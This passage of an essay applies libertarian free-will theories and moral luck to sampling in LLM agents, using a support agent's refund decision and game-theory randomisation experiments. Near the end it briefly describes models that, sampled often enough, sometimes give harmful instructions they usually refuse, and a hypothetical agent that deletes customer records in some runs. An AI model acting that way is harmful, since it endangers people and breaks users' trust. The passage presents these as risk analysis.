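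Misaki and Akiba also had a model write a hundred strings one after another with greedy decoding, and the strings became more complex as the model reasoned for longer. But a greedy rerun would normally produce the same hundred strings, so the answer will vary between runs only if the sampler supplies the variation or something in the prompt changes. The method moves the chance from the answer to the writing of the string. The network's scores are fairly even at that stage, so the sampler's draws strongly affect which string is written. The network then derives an answer from the string, which gives odds it couldn't produce by answering directly.

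### Whether a model decides to use chance

On the probability task, the prompt includes an instruction to randomise. Foster's other task, matching pennies with unequal prizes, leaves that decision to the model. The table gives the prizes as multiples of a base amount, with Row's listed first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

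Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, each player's odds depend on the other player's prizes, so Row should play Top half the time whatever k is, and Column should play Left with probability 1/k (50, 25 or 12.5 per cent). The prompt used neutral letters instead of these names and did not mention equilibrium or randomising.

With reasoning on and no tool, all six models responded to their own prize. As Row at k = 8, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies, close to the 96 per cent of people in the laboratory experiment that Foster adapted. At k = 2, where nothing distinguishes Row's two actions, they nearly always took the one listed first, and Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies.

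Foster read 68 replies closely, and every one he sampled from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 computed the equilibrium correctly before arguing for a single action. One Gemma 4 reply described its equilibrium strategy as flipping a coin, then continued "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top. Some replies as Column chose Right because it had the larger equilibrium probability, but that probability doesn't measure how good the action is. Others broke the tie by choosing the action with the higher joint earnings, which is a good way to choose between actions of equal value.

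Yang and Zhang found the same gap in a problem from biology. A fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well, and earlier counts implied that a fair procedure would assign such fragments to gene A 40 per cent of the time. Five models calculated this figure but almost never answered A.

When Foster offered the random-number tool in the game, the models differed widely.

| Model, playing Row | Used the tool at k = 2 | Used the tool at k = 8 | Top at k = 8 without the tool | Top at k = 8 with the tool available |
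|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100% | 98% | 95% | 55% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 92% | 97% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99% | 80% | 98% | 58% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 96% | 55% | 99% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 38% | 99% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 1% | 100% | 99% |

Gemma 4 used the tool when its two actions looked the same, but not when one of them offered a bigger prize. It apparently used chance to break ties and not to avoid being predictable. Foster estimates that an opponent who had studied Gemma's replies could still earn 11 per cent more than in equilibrium, compared with 24 per cent when Gemma had no tool. Against Haiku, the opponent's gain was no longer distinguishable from zero. Models that used the tool could still get the odds wrong. As Column at k = 8, Nemotron drew a number in 94 per cent of decisions but played Left 31 per cent of the time instead of 12.5.

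Declining the tool isn't necessarily irrational in a single game against a stranger, but it puts the model at a disadvantage when an opponent can learn how it usually plays. Two copies of Gemma 4 given the same prompt and playing as Row at k = 8 chose the same action 98 per cent of the time, even with the tool available, so an opponent could use what it learned from one copy against another.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) used a different method to separate the decision to randomise from the production of random numbers. In its game, two players each have seven horses of different speeds. In each round, both enter a horse they haven't used yet, and the faster one wins the point. Picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before each move, the software drew a horse at random for each model, which could enter it or choose another. Weaker models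 mostly ignored the suggestion. Stronger ones tended to follow it when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium and the opponent was also strong. They played more predictably against weak opponents, whose habits they could exploit.

Following the suggestion is weak evidence that a model decided to randomise, because it might copy any horse the prompt suggested. It is better evidence that the models' use of the suggestion varied with the opponent, since a model that copied out of habit would do so against any opponent. But Yang ran only ten tournaments for each pair of models, and in the condition where the stronger models randomised most, the prompt had already told them the best strategy.

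### Chance in the draw and chance in the text

A random number can affect a model's answer through the sampler alone, or it can appear in the text, where the network can use it to choose. In the broken-parcel case, the value 0.85 never appeared in the text, and the sampler had selected escalation before the network could process anything that depended on that value. When Foster's models used the tool, the number was in the text before they chose, so the network could compare it with a threshold or ignore it, and could mention it when explaining the choice.

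The agent in the two-step version of the parcel case doesn't randomise on purpose, even though a random draw affects the text before it acts. To randomise on purpose, an agent has to treat the result of the draw as random. If the sampler draws the sentence about unclear photographs, the network then treats that sentence as a fact about the claim. With the string method, the network treats the drawn characters as arbitrary and computes an action from them.

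These experiments weaken one argument for attributing the escalation to the network. If models generally can't give an answer a probability of 0.3 when a prompt asks for it, the network probably didn't produce the probability of 0.245 on purpose when no prompt mentioned one.

People are poor at producing randomness too. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) cites research in which over 80 per cent of the coin-flip sequences that people made up began with heads. In a small trial by Yang, a human player of the horse game kept losing through predictable strategies, and broke even only after using prime numbers as a source of randomness. The player's earlier moves were still the player's own, so a language model's difficulty with randomising doesn't show that the escalation belonged to the sampler or to nobody.

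The failures also come from cases where the random draw had almost no effect on the answer. Gemma 4 chose the likelier letter all 3,840 times, and greedy decoding would almost certainly have given the same answers. Those replies are therefore little evidence about whether the network or the sampler makes the choice when the network gives an action a probability of 0.245 and the draw selects it.

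## Where libertarian accounts of free will place chance

When Gemma 4 reasoned its way to the likelier letter, the many random draws along the way never changed its answer. Philosophers who write about free will also distinguish chance that affects what someone decides from chance that makes no difference. Libertarians hold that people have free will and that this requires some of their choices to be undetermined, but they disagree about which events in a decision have to be undetermined. Every draw in a language agent has a known position in the text, so researchers can check which of these accounts the agent resembles.

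### Why free will would need chance

Robert Kane accepts that many kinds of freedom are compatible with determinism, such as acting voluntarily and for one's own reasons. But Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, reserves "free will" for the power to be the ultimate creator of one's own purposes. Someone who has this power must be at least partly responsible for anything that was sufficient to produce her action. If her character made the action inevitable, she must have helped to form that character through earlier choices. The same applies to the character behind those choices, and so on without end, unless some of her past actions had no sufficient cause. Kane calls these undetermined actions self-forming, and he allows that the character they form may determine her later actions.

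Kane's view therefore doesn't rule out free will in a support agent with greedy decoding merely because the text and the network determine whether it gives a refund. The network's history also matters. During reinforcement learning, the sampler's draws affect the weights, so chance helps to form the finished agent's policy. But these draws would count as self-forming only if they were actions for which the agent was responsible. The developers chose the rewards that determined which draws training reinforced, and a partly random history doesn't make the policy one that the agent made for itself.

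Balaguer's handbook chapter *Libertarianism* (2023) gives a stricter definition. A person is free in the libertarian sense if some of her decisions are both undetermined and suitably non-random, and the indeterminacy helps to make them non-random. By "non-random" he means that the agent is involved in the right way, for example by controlling the choice. If Martians controlled all her decisions remotely, chance events in their signals wouldn't make her free. If her desires produced each decision with a probability of at least 0.9999999, the decisions would be undetermined, strictly speaking, but the indeterminacy would add nothing to her control. The same would be true of a customer-support agent that issued refunds with that probability, since replacing its sampler with greedy decoding would change at most one case in ten million.

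Libertarians need chance to play some part in free choice, but they also need to avoid the luck objection that no one controls an undetermined outcome. Some place the important chance event before the moment of choice, and others place it at that moment.

### Chance in what comes to mind

Dennett's *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978) begins with places where chance would not help a libertarian. In his first example, a person answers ten easy questions, such as whether fish swim, on a box that has Yes and No buttons and Yes and No pedals. Once a minute, a radium randomiser determines whether she must use the buttons or the pedals, and a screen displays the result. A physicist who knew everything about her brain couldn't predict whether she would move a finger or a foot, but anyone who knew that she wanted the reward for correct answers could predict all ten answers.

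Dennett then moves the randomiser into her nervous system, where it determines which of several hundred identical soup cans she reaches for. Chance now operates inside her, but only on matters she doesn't care about. He remarks that a libertarian wouldn't be relieved to learn that his decision to murder a neighbour was determined but the path of the blow wasn't. Much of the randomness in a support agent is similar. If every run ends in the same refund, but some begin with "I'm sorry to hear that" and others with "Sorry about the damage", the random draws have affected only the wording.

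Dennett's own proposal places chance in the deliberation that precedes a decision. A process in the person's mind generates considerations, partly at random. She rejects some as irrelevant, weighs the others and decides. His example is Jones, who has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore. She thinks of considerations A to F, which on balance favour Swarthmore, and accepts that job. She then thinks of G and realises that it would have made her choose Chicago. If chance determined whether G occurred to her in time, nobody could have predicted her decision with certainty, but she would have had reasons for taking either job.

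Dennett says one advantage is that Jones's intelligence determines which chance events matter, because she assesses whatever comes to mind. A moral education can also make some considerations more likely to occur to a person without fixing her decisions. He compares deciding to constructing a geometry proof, which involves choosing intelligently among possible steps, rather than to long division, which only requires applying rules correctly. He thinks it would be "insane" to want chance to intervene after someone had finished deliberating and identified the best option. But he concedes that a deterministic source of patternless numbers might work just as well, so the proposal may not need real indeterminacy.

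The philosopher Alfred Mele developed a similar position, modest libertarianism, in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. He didn't endorse it, since he is agnostic about whether free will is compatible with determinism. According to passages quoted in Information Philosopher's *Alfred Mele's Modest Libertarianism*, he wanted to allow chance only where people would lack control anyway. Nobody controls everything that comes to mind, even in a deterministic world. Mele imagines someone whose directly relevant beliefs and desires are all certain to come to mind, while chance determines whether some indirectly relevant ones do. That can be enough to leave more than one decision possible. The considerations that come to mind don't settle her decision, because she can reject them or look for others, so she can sometimes make up for bad luck, such as a misleading thought.

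In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele also imagines chance coming after judgment. Once a person judges one action best, each possible decision gets a segment of a roulette wheel in her head, with larger segments for more probable decisions. Where the ball lands determines what she decides. Mele considers her decision partly a matter of luck even if the ball lands in the large segment for the action she judged best. The sampler draws a token in almost the same way.

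A sampling agent can resemble either Dennett's model or the roulette wheel, depending on how much its earlier draws leave undecided. In the parcel case, the two-step agent writes that the damage qualifies in 75 per cent of its runs, and in the rest it writes that the photographs are unclear. The table compares it with two other agents that write these sentences at the same rates. The last column shows how much of the uncertainty about whether the agent will issue a refund the sentence removes on average.

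| Agent | Refund after "qualifies" | Refund after "unclear" | Refund overall | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original two-step agent | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.665 | 19% |
| Nearly certain after the sentence | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.745 | 90% |
| Even odds after either sentence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |

For the original agent, the sentence reduces the entropy of "refund or not" by 0.172 bits, from 0.920 to an average of 0.748. Most of the uncertainty remains until later draws, as with the roulette wheel. The second agent is closer to Dennett's model, because chance determines what it writes and its action almost always follows from the text.

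An engineer could estimate these figures by keeping the text up to a chosen sentence and rerunning the agent from there. If the true probability were 0.80, 400 reruns would usually give an estimate within four percentage points of it. Comparing complete runs is less informative. Yagubyan found that most divergence began in the first two steps, which suggests that early draws often matter. But this shows only where runs first separated. The final action might still have been open at that point, or the runs might have reached the same action by different routes.

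Researchers can also look for a decision in the network's internal activity before the agent has written anything. But two runs that start from the same text have the same internal activity until the first draw, apart from small numerical differences, so a method that reads this activity must make the same prediction for both. For the second agent in the table, the best possible prediction is that it will issue a refund, which is right in 74.5 per cent of runs. If a method could predict the action almost perfectly before the first draw, the draws would have almost no effect on which action the agent took.

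Even the second agent fits Dennett's model imperfectly. Jones's considerations come to mind by chance, but she then judges them for herself. In the language agent, the sampler also draws the words that express the agent's judgment. For example, "The photographs are unclear" is already a verdict, and if the photographs are in fact clear, drawing it gives the agent a false premise rather than a neglected consideration. The match would be closer if the sampler drew a suggestion to look at the photographs again, and the network then gave the correct verdict a probability near 1. Dennett also values a person's decision to stop deliberating, but in many reasoning models the sampler draws the token that ends deliberation.

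Mele could reply that his position doesn't require everything after the first stage to be deterministic. He holds only that chance at other points doesn't help the libertarian. He could also treat the false sentence as the kind of bad luck that an agent can sometimes correct. This second reply is stronger for an agent that can reopen the photographs than for one that has to continue from what it has written.

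Many libertarians want more than this. Information Philosopher's discussion of Kane sets out an objection using the example of Mike, who deliberates in the way Dennett and Mele describe. Chance thoughts enter Mike's mind without his control, and his existing desires and beliefs then determine how he reacts, so the part he controls involves no chance. Mele reports Clarke's criticism that views of this type add no power of control beyond what compatibilists already accept. Mele doesn't regard this as an objection, because he set out to combine compatibilist control with some indeterminism.

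### Competing efforts of will

Kane places the indeterminacy at the moment of choice. His best-known example is a businesswoman who, on her way to an important meeting, sees an assault in an alley. She is torn between stopping to get help, which she believes is right, and going on for the sake of her ambitions. Kane suggests that this conflict makes her brain sensitive to tiny undetermined events in her neurons. Whether she stops or goes on, she succeeds in doing something she wanted and tried to do.

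Kane first considers efforts with only one aim. An angry husband swings his arm at his wife's favourite glass table, and undetermined events in his nerves make it uncertain whether he will break it. If he does, he can't excuse himself by blaming chance. Kane also imagines three assassins, with 50, 80 and 100 per cent chances of success, who each kill a prime minister. He thinks it would be absurd to give the first assassin half the sentence of the third. In these cases, chance is an obstacle to what someone is trying to do, and he is responsible if he succeeds despite it.

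Kane supposes that the businesswoman has two connected networks of neurons at work, one for each of her aims. Her desire to do one thing creates the noise that hinders her effort to do the other. When either network reaches the threshold for a choice, it has overcome the interference from the other. He compares this to solving two mathematical problems at once, when each makes it harder to concentrate on the other. Whichever choice she makes, she succeeds in something she was trying to do.

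Critics have objected to several parts of this account. Campbell reports that some find it incoherent for a person to try to do two incompatible things at once. Others object that trying to do both would make her responsible for too much, because people are responsible for what they try to do as well as for what they do. Still others object to where Kane locates the indeterminacy.

A support agent may have conflicting instructions to satisfy customers and to protect the company from false claims. The broken parcel could then raise the scores of both refunding and escalating. The closer these scores are, the more the sampler's draw affects which action the agent takes. This partly resembles the businesswoman's case.

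But the conflict doesn't produce the randomness. The sampler in effect adds a random amount to each score, and at a temperature of 1 these amounts have a standard deviation of 1.28, whether the scores are far apart or equal. The noise that gets in the way of a refund comes from the same generator that supplies noise to both actions, not from the case for escalating. That generator would supply similar numbers for an unrelated task, such as writing a poem.

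The two efforts are also hard to find. A score of 1 for escalation affects the odds, but it isn't a sustained attempt to escalate. Kane could instead look for effort in the agent's behaviour over many steps. He argues that people don't need to control each neuron to control their actions, as long as the larger process can reach its goal despite interference. An agent that began to process a refund, wrote an irrelevant sentence, corrected itself and then issued the refund would be a reasonable parallel to the husband and the table. By the reasoning about the three assassins, a probability of only 0.665 wouldn't make the refund any less the agent's own.

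This helps with the refund but not with the escalation. Kane says that an assassin who misses because his arm wavers fails merely by chance, because he wasn't also trying to miss. An escalation would be a similar failure if the agent had been trying only to issue a refund. It would count as a success only if the agent had also been trying to escalate the case, and one draw of 0.85 is no evidence that it was.

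McCall and Lowe use Kane's example to defend a different model, in which deliberation is a continuous indeterministic process that doesn't depend on a single undetermined event at the end. A language agent resembles this model in one respect, since its reasoning may involve hundreds of draws before it acts. But more draws don't supply the effort that a single draw lacks. Any effort would have to come from what the network does between draws, for example when it gives high scores to tokens that bring the reasoning back to the customer's request.

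### Torn decisions

Balaguer also puts the important indeterminacy at the moment of choice, but he doesn't require two efforts. He relies on what he calls torn decisions, in which a person has reasons for more than one option, feels torn about which is best, and decides without resolving the conflict. His example is Ralph, who is torn between chocolate and apple pie and orders chocolate. Choosing among identical cans of soup isn't usually a torn decision, because most people don't feel torn about it.

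Ralph's feeling torn does not show that his choice was undetermined. Balaguer calls a torn decision wholly undetermined if the tied options have roughly equal probabilities at the moment of choice and nothing else significantly influences which one the person takes. Earlier events may have determined that Ralph would choose, that he would choose between these two pies, and that each would have a probability of 0.5, as long as they did not determine which pie he chose.

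Balaguer argues that if Ralph's choice of pie was undetermined, Ralph controlled it. The choice was conscious and intentional, it came from his reasons, and nothing outside his conscious reasons and thought significantly influenced it. His conscious act of choosing therefore settled the matter, and nothing made him choose as he did. The indeterminacy contributes to this control only by ruling out an outside influence that would have destroyed it.

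The third agent in the table comes closest to this, because it has even odds of issuing a refund when it reaches the final draw. The agent in the original parcel case isn't close, because it clearly favours a refund. In *A Scientifically Reputable Version of Indeterministic Libertarian Free Will*, Balaguer (2012) replies to comments about unequal odds. If a person feels completely torn but the true probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, he considers the decision free for all practical purposes. If they consciously lean towards one option, the decision isn't torn and needs a separate argument. He thinks a libertarian could say either that they will take the option they lean towards or that the probabilities will match how strongly they lean. Greedy decoding resembles the first possibility and sampling at a temperature of 1 resembles the second, provided that the scores measure how strongly the agent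 leans.

Even when the network gives the options equal odds, the sampler uses a random number to select the action. One commenter on Balaguer's talk describes a similar case. Louis is cutting wood for a doghouse and is torn between finishing it and injuring himself. A random quantum event makes the saw blade jump, and he loses two fingers. Louis had reasons for both outcomes, and which one occurred was undetermined, but he didn't decide to injure himself. Balaguer agrees, and holds that if an outside event settles which option someone takes, it damages her authorship and control, whether or not the event is random.

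Treating the sampler's draw as a torn decision faces a serious problem, because the draw settles the action but has nothing to do with the agent's reasons. A defender of the whole-system view could reply that the generator belongs to the agent and that the draw is part of its choice. Balaguer argues similarly about the brain. He says that if quantum events settled Ralph's choice, they did so as parts of the choice and didn't come before it. He adds that Ralph doesn't need to control each of those events separately, just as a person can own a car without anyone worrying about who owns its particles.

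But putting the generator in the same computer as the network wouldn't satisfy Balaguer. He counts unconscious compulsions, and non-mental events in a person's brain before the choice, as outside influences, even though they occur inside the person's head. An ordinary sampler draws the random number u before looking up the action, so the event that settles the choice appears to come before the choice itself. Treating these steps as a single event might answer that objection, but the event would still have to be a conscious choice. When asked how his view distinguishes a person from a machine that selects at random, Balaguer replies that a nonconscious machine wouldn't have free will of any sort. His account therefore can't show that a sampling agent is free without separate evidence that it is conscious.

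Balaguer considers it an open empirical question whether people make undetermined choices of this kind. He discusses a brain-scanning study by Haynes in which subjects chose when to press a left or right button. Activity in two brain regions predicted the button 7 to 10 seconds before the conscious decision, but with at best 60 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Balaguer suggests that perhaps 20 per cent of the subjects had unconsciously planned which button to press. If the scans predicted all of their choices and half of everyone else's, the accuracy would be 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50, or 60 per cent. Accuracy would also be 60 per cent if prior activity gave every subject a 60 per cent chance of pressing one button and 40 per cent the other. Balaguer considers his explanation better, partly because the regions are associated with storing plans, but the overall accuracy is consistent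 with both.

An engineer can read a language agent's probabilities immediately before each final draw and see whether a fifth of the cases are nearly certain and the others are even, or whether every case has odds of 60 to 40. If the odds are even, that establishes only one of Balaguer's conditions. It doesn't show that the agent is conscious, or that the random number that breaks the tie is part of its choice.

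### The agent as a cause

Some libertarians think that no arrangement of chance events is enough for free will. On agent-causal views, which O'Connor and Clarke have developed, the agent herself causes her free decisions. This causation doesn't reduce to events causing other events, such as her desire raising the probability of an action. Balaguer counts Steward's view among these accounts.

An agent-causalist can say that Ralph's reasons made either choice of pie possible and gave each its probability, but didn't cause him to choose chocolate rather than apple. If Ralph didn't cause that either, he didn't control which pie he chose. The philosopher Derk Pereboom has raised this kind of objection against Balaguer. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary on Potter and Mitchell's 2025 defence of libertarian free will, likewise argues against libertarianism in general that indeterminism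 can't make a choice any more up to the agent. Agent-causalists instead conclude that libertarians need a further kind of cause.

Balaguer responds by distinguishing control that requires agent causation from control that doesn't. If Ralph's choice was undetermined in the right way, he had the second kind, which Balaguer thinks is valuable enough to count as a libertarian form of freedom. Balaguer treats whether ordinary people mean the first kind when they talk about control as a question about how they use the word.

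For an agent-causalist, it makes no difference whether the sampler's important draw selects a sentence about photographs or the refund itself. The network's computations and the sampler's draws are all events, and neither moving the chance nor replacing the pseudorandom generator with a physical source of randomness would add an agent that causes the result. Someone who believed that a language agent had the power of agent causation would have to say what the agent contributes to the escalation besides the events in the network, the sampler and the loop. Critics of agent causation ask the same question about people and the events in their brains, so its defenders need a better reason to think that people have a power the software lacks than that engineers can describe the software as a series of events.

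## Running the same choice again: luck, explanation and blame

Peter van Inwagen, a libertarian about free will, thinks an undetermined choice would look like chance even with agent causation. In "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000), he asks what we would see if the same choice happened again and again. He still believes people have free will, and he calls it a mystery because he thinks his argument must contain a mistake but can't find it.

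### The rollback argument

Van Inwagen imagines that Alice is deciding whether to lie, and that nothing in the past determines what she will do. After she chooses, God returns the universe to the moment before her choice and replays it many times. In the passage quoted in Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, Alice tells the truth in 493 of 1,001 replays and lies in the other 508. Anyone watching would come to regard the outcome of the next replay as a matter of chance. Alice made her original choice in the same conditions, so that was a matter of chance too.

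Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, breaks the argument into three premises:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the share of replays in which she lies would become ever more likely to settle at a definite number as the replays went on.
2. If the share would settle at a definite number, then lying had that probability just before she chose in the actual case.
3. An act that has a definite probability at a certain time can't be a free act at that time.

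Together the premises imply that no undetermined act is free. They include nothing about how Alice chooses, so the argument should apply equally whether her choice came from reasons, efforts of will or Alice as an agent-cause.

An engineer can rerun the support agent's choice under nearly identical conditions, though nobody can rewind Alice's universe. She restores the message, the account history and the instructions, keeps the server's arithmetic the same, and runs the agent 1,000 times at T = 1. She should get about 665 refunds, 245 escalations and 90 questions. If she repeated all 1,000 runs many times, she would get between 636 and 694 refunds about 95 per cent of the time.

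God resets everything, but she must not, because resetting a pseudorandom generator would make every run end in the same action. To keep the comparison with Alice, we will suppose for now that the random number u comes from a physical process that nothing earlier determines.

### Whether a free act can have a probability

Buchak disputes the first premise. Van Inwagen expects the share of lies to settle because of the law of large numbers, but that law applies only to trials that already have a fixed probability, and the argument is supposed to establish that Alice's choice has one. If it doesn't, Alice might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on, so that the share of lies swings between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever. A libertarian who accepts the third premise can therefore say that free acts have no definite probability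 beforehand.

This defence isn't available for the support agent, because a refund has a known probability of 0.665 before the draw, and nobody has to infer it from a long series of replays. Anyone who thinks a definite probability rules out freedom must conclude that the refund wasn't free. Buchak herself gives the example of an act that depends on a coin flip just before it happens, and says it is no more up to the agent than a determined act.

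Those who accept the third premise would presumably deny that the agent is free, even if the engineer freely chose the temperature. If her choice was free and had no definite probability, the escalation had none until she made it. Once she has made it, though, the escalation has a probability of 0.245 at T = 1 or 0.307 at T = 2. Buchak considers a case of this kind. If Alice's lying has a definite probability given something that Mary freely does, those who accept the third premise will presumably say that Alice isn't free once Mary has done it.

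Most libertarians resist the third premise, including Kane and Balaguer, whose accounts let a free choice have a definite probability. Pruss (2022) argues that a settled frequency isn't evidence against an agent's control. He considers the three possible results of the replays. If every replay came out the same way, the choice would look determined. If the frequency of one option never settled, that would hardly suggest that Alice was in charge. The remaining possibility is that the frequency settles somewhere between 0 and 1, and if that also counts against control, it is hard to see what result could count in favour of control.

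Van Inwagen supports his conclusion with an example. A candidate asks a friend to keep a damaging secret, but the friend knows there is a 43 per cent chance he will reveal it, so he is in no position to promise silence. Someone who believed he was able to keep silent could make that promise. Van Inwagen therefore concludes that the friend shouldn't believe he is able to keep silent.

The example works partly because nothing the friend does beforehand can change the odds. People can usually change them, for instance by deciding in the morning to say nothing all day. Similarly, once the sampler has drawn "I'll refund you today", a language agent's network might give a refund a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.665. The promise would make the agent's later action more reliable, but it wouldn't show that the agent controlled whether to promise, since the sampler drew the promise too.

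### A randomiser in the head

Shabo makes a similar argument in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* without relying on the word "chance". He holds that an action is up to someone only if she exercises an ability to select between two actions, and could equally have exercised that ability by taking the other.

His example begins with a machine called the Randomizer. When Clara turns its key, a quantum process lights either a red or a white lamp with equal probability. Turning the key may be up to Clara, but which lamp lights isn't up to anybody. Scientists have also hidden a smaller device in her head that works only half the time. When it works, it scrambles her deliberation just before she decides whether to turn the key, making both decisions equally likely. When it fails, her own undetermined deliberation happens to give the same odds.

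Shabo then imagines hundreds of replays. In some, the device randomises Clara's decision, which is then no more up to her than the colour of the lamp. In others, the device fails and she decides by herself. In both kinds, her brain is in an equivalent state just before the decision. Shabo can't find anything in the second kind that gives Clara power over which decision she makes. Her unassisted decision is based on her reasons and the randomised one isn't, but he replies that this doesn't make it up to her which set of reasons prevails.

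Libertarians can answer that ordinary human choices don't come out of a known randomising device, whereas the support agent's actions do. The device in Clara's head differs from the sampler because it replaces her odds with even ones, while the sampler uses the network's odds. Shabo would probably not think this difference matters. He asks whether the outcome was up to Clara once the odds were in place, apart from any influence she had over them, and he sees nothing special about even odds. By that standard, neither the escalation nor the refund was up to the agent.

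Under Shabo's argument, any undetermined human choice would have to meet this demanding standard. Someone who rejects the standard for Clara needs to say what her unassisted decision has that the randomised one lacks. If the answer is that her unassisted decision came from her reasons, the support agent partly meets that condition, because the odds of its choices depend on the complaint.

### Why this run and not the other

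Mele has examined a version of the luck objection that compares only two cases and doesn't rely on frequencies, although he rejects its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* illustrates the reasoning with a person who decides to steal. If her decision was undetermined, there is a possible world with exactly the same history in which she decides otherwise. Nothing about her before the decision explains the difference, so it is a matter of luck, and she isn't responsible for her decision.

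The objection depends on the difference between explaining an event and explaining a contrast. In the parcel case, the scores explain why a refund was likely, but not why the two runs differed.

Yet the contrast does have an explanation, which is that the two runs drew different random numbers. The thief's case is supposed to have no such explanation. The engineer can fully explain why the agent escalated instead of refunding, but this doesn't make the agent look any more in control. So explaining a contrast isn't enough for control, at least when the explanation has nothing to do with the agent's reasons. This supports Shabo's suggestion that the demand for such explanations may result from doubts about control as much as it causes them.

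*Luck and Agent-Causation* (2015) allows that freedom may depend on control rather than luck itself, but argues that we often can't tell whether someone lacked control without first asking whether the event was lucky for her. Engineers can judge control more easily in software, because they can change the complaint, the scores or the random number one at a time and see which changes alter the action.

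Elzein explains that one way to answer the luck objection is to deny that contrastive explanations bear on control. For example, a nurse who finds a vein at the first attempt with nine patients out of ten controls where the needle goes when she succeeds. Her success is not an accident, even if nothing explains why her hand was steady with this patient and not with an identical one yesterday.

The reply is convincing when the outcome is the one the agent was aiming at. Suppose the support agent's probability of giving a refund is 0.665 when the parcel is broken and 0.05 when the customer just dislikes the colour. A broken parcel then raises the chance of a refund by 61.5 percentage points, so in a reasonable sense the system controls refunds. The reply is much less convincing for the escalation. The nurse doesn't control her misses, and a defender of the agent would have to show that it was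 aiming at escalation as well. Kane's competing efforts raised the same difficulty.

Another reply is that the demand for a contrastive explanation can be met. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, the thief's desire for money raised the probability of stealing and helped to cause her decision, and that is enough to explain it. If she had refrained, her desire to act rightly would have explained that. In the parcel case, the company's warnings about false claims might have raised the probability of escalation from 0.10 to 0.245, which would help to explain how the agent came to escalate. But the same warnings were in the prompt when it issued a refund, so they don't explain why the two runs differed.

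The contrast can matter even if control doesn't depend on it. If two customers with the same history send the same complaint about the same product and only one gets her money back, the other can reasonably ask why. The company can truthfully tell her that her random number was 0.85, but that isn't a reason for treating her differently. A company can at least defend using a lottery to hand out a scarce benefit, but refunds for broken parcels aren't scarce.

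Mele offers a different reply. A person's past actions influence which options she has now and how probable each one is, so she may be responsible for those probabilities. To avoid an endless regress, Mele starts with a young child who decides not to snatch his sister's toy. The child deserves a little credit even though there was a chance he would take it, and these small responsibilities add up over a lifetime.

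Earlier decisions also shaped the support agent's odds, but most of them were made by the developers who chose the training rewards, the company that wrote the instructions and whoever set the temperature. If responsibility for an undetermined action depends partly on who shaped its probability, they bear much of that responsibility.

### Judging the odds or the action

In "Moral Luck", an essay from the 1970s, the philosopher Thomas Nagel describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he will have only minor negligence to regret. He has no control over whether a child appears. Nagel finds it very plausible that people shouldn't be blamed for what they can't control, but he also thinks our judgments constantly depend on such things, and he doesn't claim to have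 a solution.

Many people try to resolve the driver's case by judging what he did and ignoring the outcome. He drove with bad brakes, exactly like the luckier driver, so they are equally at fault. This solution doesn't work for the support agent, because luck affected what the agent did, whereas it affected only what happened after the drivers acted. The agent's two runs started from the same odds but produced different actions. To remove luck from the judgment, one has to ignore the action too and judge only the distribution it came from.

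We can rarely judge people that way, since nobody can rerun a person's decision a thousand times. We infer someone's character from what they did. An engineer can measure the distribution of an agent's choices, which changes how much she can learn from a single action.

Suppose one version of an agent deletes a customer's records by mistake in 1 per cent of its runs, and another does so in 0.01 per cent. An engineer has one of them and thinks it equally likely to be either. If it deletes the records on its first run, the odds become 100 to 1 that she has the worse version, so the outcome is strong evidence about the agent. But if she has already measured each version's rate over a million runs, one more deletion by either adds almost no evidence about that version.

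The rate is therefore the right basis for choosing a version, and a lucky week doesn't make the worse version better. The run that deleted the records had the same odds beforehand as every other run of its version, so there is no reason to treat it as more defective than the others. But a customer who has lost her records is owed an apology and compensation for that loss, however low the average rate is.

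### When many unpredictable runs make harm predictable

An event that is unlikely in any one run can be almost certain over many runs. If each of 1,000 independent runs has a 1 per cent chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99996

or 99.996 per cent, and the expected number of harmful actions is ten.

| Chance of harm in each run | At least one in 100 runs | At least one in 1,000 runs | At least one in 10,000 runs |
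|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63.4% | 99.996% | Over 99.999% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Even if van Inwagen is right that the next replay is a matter of chance, his spectator could predict the overall results of the next thousand fairly accurately. A company whose agent handles a thousand cases a day is in the same position. It can foresee that the agent will harm somebody, though not which customer, and it could have added a check or decided not to deploy the agent.

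Suppose that a thousand companies each run the agent once, and about ten of them cause harm. All thousand took the same 1 per cent risk, so people who blame only those ten are blaming them for bad luck, as they do with Nagel's drivers. No single company could have expected to cause harm, but the provider that supplied the agent to all of them could expect some harm as confidently as a company that ran it a thousand times.

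The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If all thousand runs used the same text and the same random numbers, there would be a 1 per cent chance of a thousand harmful actions and a 99 per cent chance of none. The expected number would still be ten, but the company could no longer count on seeing a small failure before a large one.

Real queries don't all carry the same risk, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general formula. They call the probability that a given query produces a certain behaviour its elicitation probability, pᵢ. The chance that n queries, with one answer each, produce the behaviour at least once is

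1 − Π (1 − pᵢ)

They found that many queries had elicitation probabilities above zero but below 0.01. When sampled enough times, a model sometimes gave useful harmful instructions even in response to requests it usually refuses.

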